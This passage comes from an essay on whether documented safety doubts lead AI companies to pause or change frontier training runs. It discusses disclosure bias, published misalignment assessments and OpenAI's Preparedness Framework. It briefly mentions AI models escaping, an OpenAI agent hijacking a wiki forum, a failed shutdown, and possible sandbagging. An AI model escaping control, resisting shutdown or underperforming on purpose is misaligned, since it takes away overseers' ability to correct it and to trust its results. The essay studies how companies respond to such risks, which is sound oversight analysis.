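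The other difficulty is that a sensible company would respond more strongly to an incident than to a caveat. Suppose a two-week pause costs $100 million and would prevent an escape that costs $1 billion. The pause is worth it if the chance of that escape is above 10%. If a reviewer's caveat puts the chance at 2%, the company should continue the run. If the model then escapes once, the chance of another escape might rise to 30%, and the company should stop.

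With a $100 billion catastrophe, the break-even chance falls to 0.1%, and the reviewer's 2% is well above that. Waiting for an incident is therefore reasonable when a company could survive the harm and learn from it, but a very bad policy otherwise. Almost all of the record so far concerns harms that companies could survive, so it doesn't show how a company would act on a well-supported 2% chance of one it couldn't.

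#### Plans that nobody announced

Outsiders also see a biased sample. Suppose that in one year a company drops eight training runs at the planning stage because of written doubts, but doesn't announce these decisions. Two other runs stop after incidents and make the news. Outsiders would know only about those two, although doubts had prevented four times as many.

Incidents are harder to keep quiet than decisions not to start a training run, because they often have victims. Even so, TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI held back news of another incident while it dealt with the Hugging Face affair, and that it was preparing a framework for disclosures. A company that takes weeks to disclose an incident that affected outsiders has much less reason to disclose a run it never started.

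Selective publication can also hide failures. If an engineer objects to a run and a manager overrules the objection, neither has much reason to publish the exchange. Outsiders don't know whether dropped plans outnumber ignored warnings, so the published record is weaker evidence, but it doesn't support the opposite view.

The visible sample is also very small. None of five published assessments of misalignment (DeepMind's scheming case, Anthropic's pilot, and Anthropic's three ratings in February, April and August 2026) is known to have stopped a training run. Even if each had an independent 45% chance of stopping one, there would be about a 5% chance that none did. These assessments were also unlikely to stop a run because they mostly concerned models that already existed, and several came out after release. They show that companies seldom write such assessments to stop a run, but they are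 much weaker evidence of what would happen if a company did.

#### Safeguards count as an effect

A stated doubt can make a model safer without delaying it, so counting only stopped runs misses some of the effect of such doubts. The precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent arguably reduced risk more than a two-week pause with unchanged safeguards would have.

But safeguards are also the easiest response for a company that wants to continue, so companies are likely to act on doubts that have a known remedy, such as a classifier for biological questions. When a doubt has no known remedy, such as whether a model is sandbagging, the company has to choose between going ahead and stopping. In the published cases it usually goes ahead and records the doubt. The doubts that are hardest to resolve may therefore have the least effect on decisions, even though they matter most for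 a very capable model.

#### Earlier warnings and later pauses

A caveat may also affect a decision long after it was written. OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in 2023, before it had a model near the top threshold. When the evidence about Astra arrived, the framework already gave staff a basis for arguing that a "Critical" model needed special treatment during training. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, Altman also referred to an earlier promise to act, and more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories had signed a call to slow down.

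A threshold with a consequence attached seems to have prompted action faster than scattered warning signs did. OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra within days of the internal tests that raised the concern. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI admitted in its technical report that early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Two cases cannot establish this pattern, particularly as an evaluation result is easier to recognise than an unfamiliar kind of attack. The failed shutdown in September also shows that a written procedure does not guarantee a quick response.

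A competing explanation is that OpenAI was protecting its reputation. After the Hugging Face incident, it faced scrutiny from lawmakers, reporters and its own industry, and it may have cited the framework because a planned response looks better than a forced one. OpenAI would then have acted because of the incident and used the framework only to describe its decision. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to see a pause that followed from a recorded doubt when nothing had gone wrong.

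OpenAI's largest planned run was the closest to such a case, because the company held it back for lack of evidence about a model it had not yet trained. BNN Bloomberg and KSL reported the October resumption, but neither mentioned that run specifically. If OpenAI published when it let the run start, what evidence it had by then, and what level of evidence it had asked for beforehand, outsiders could check whether the doubt had delayed the run until someone resolved it or only until attention had faded.
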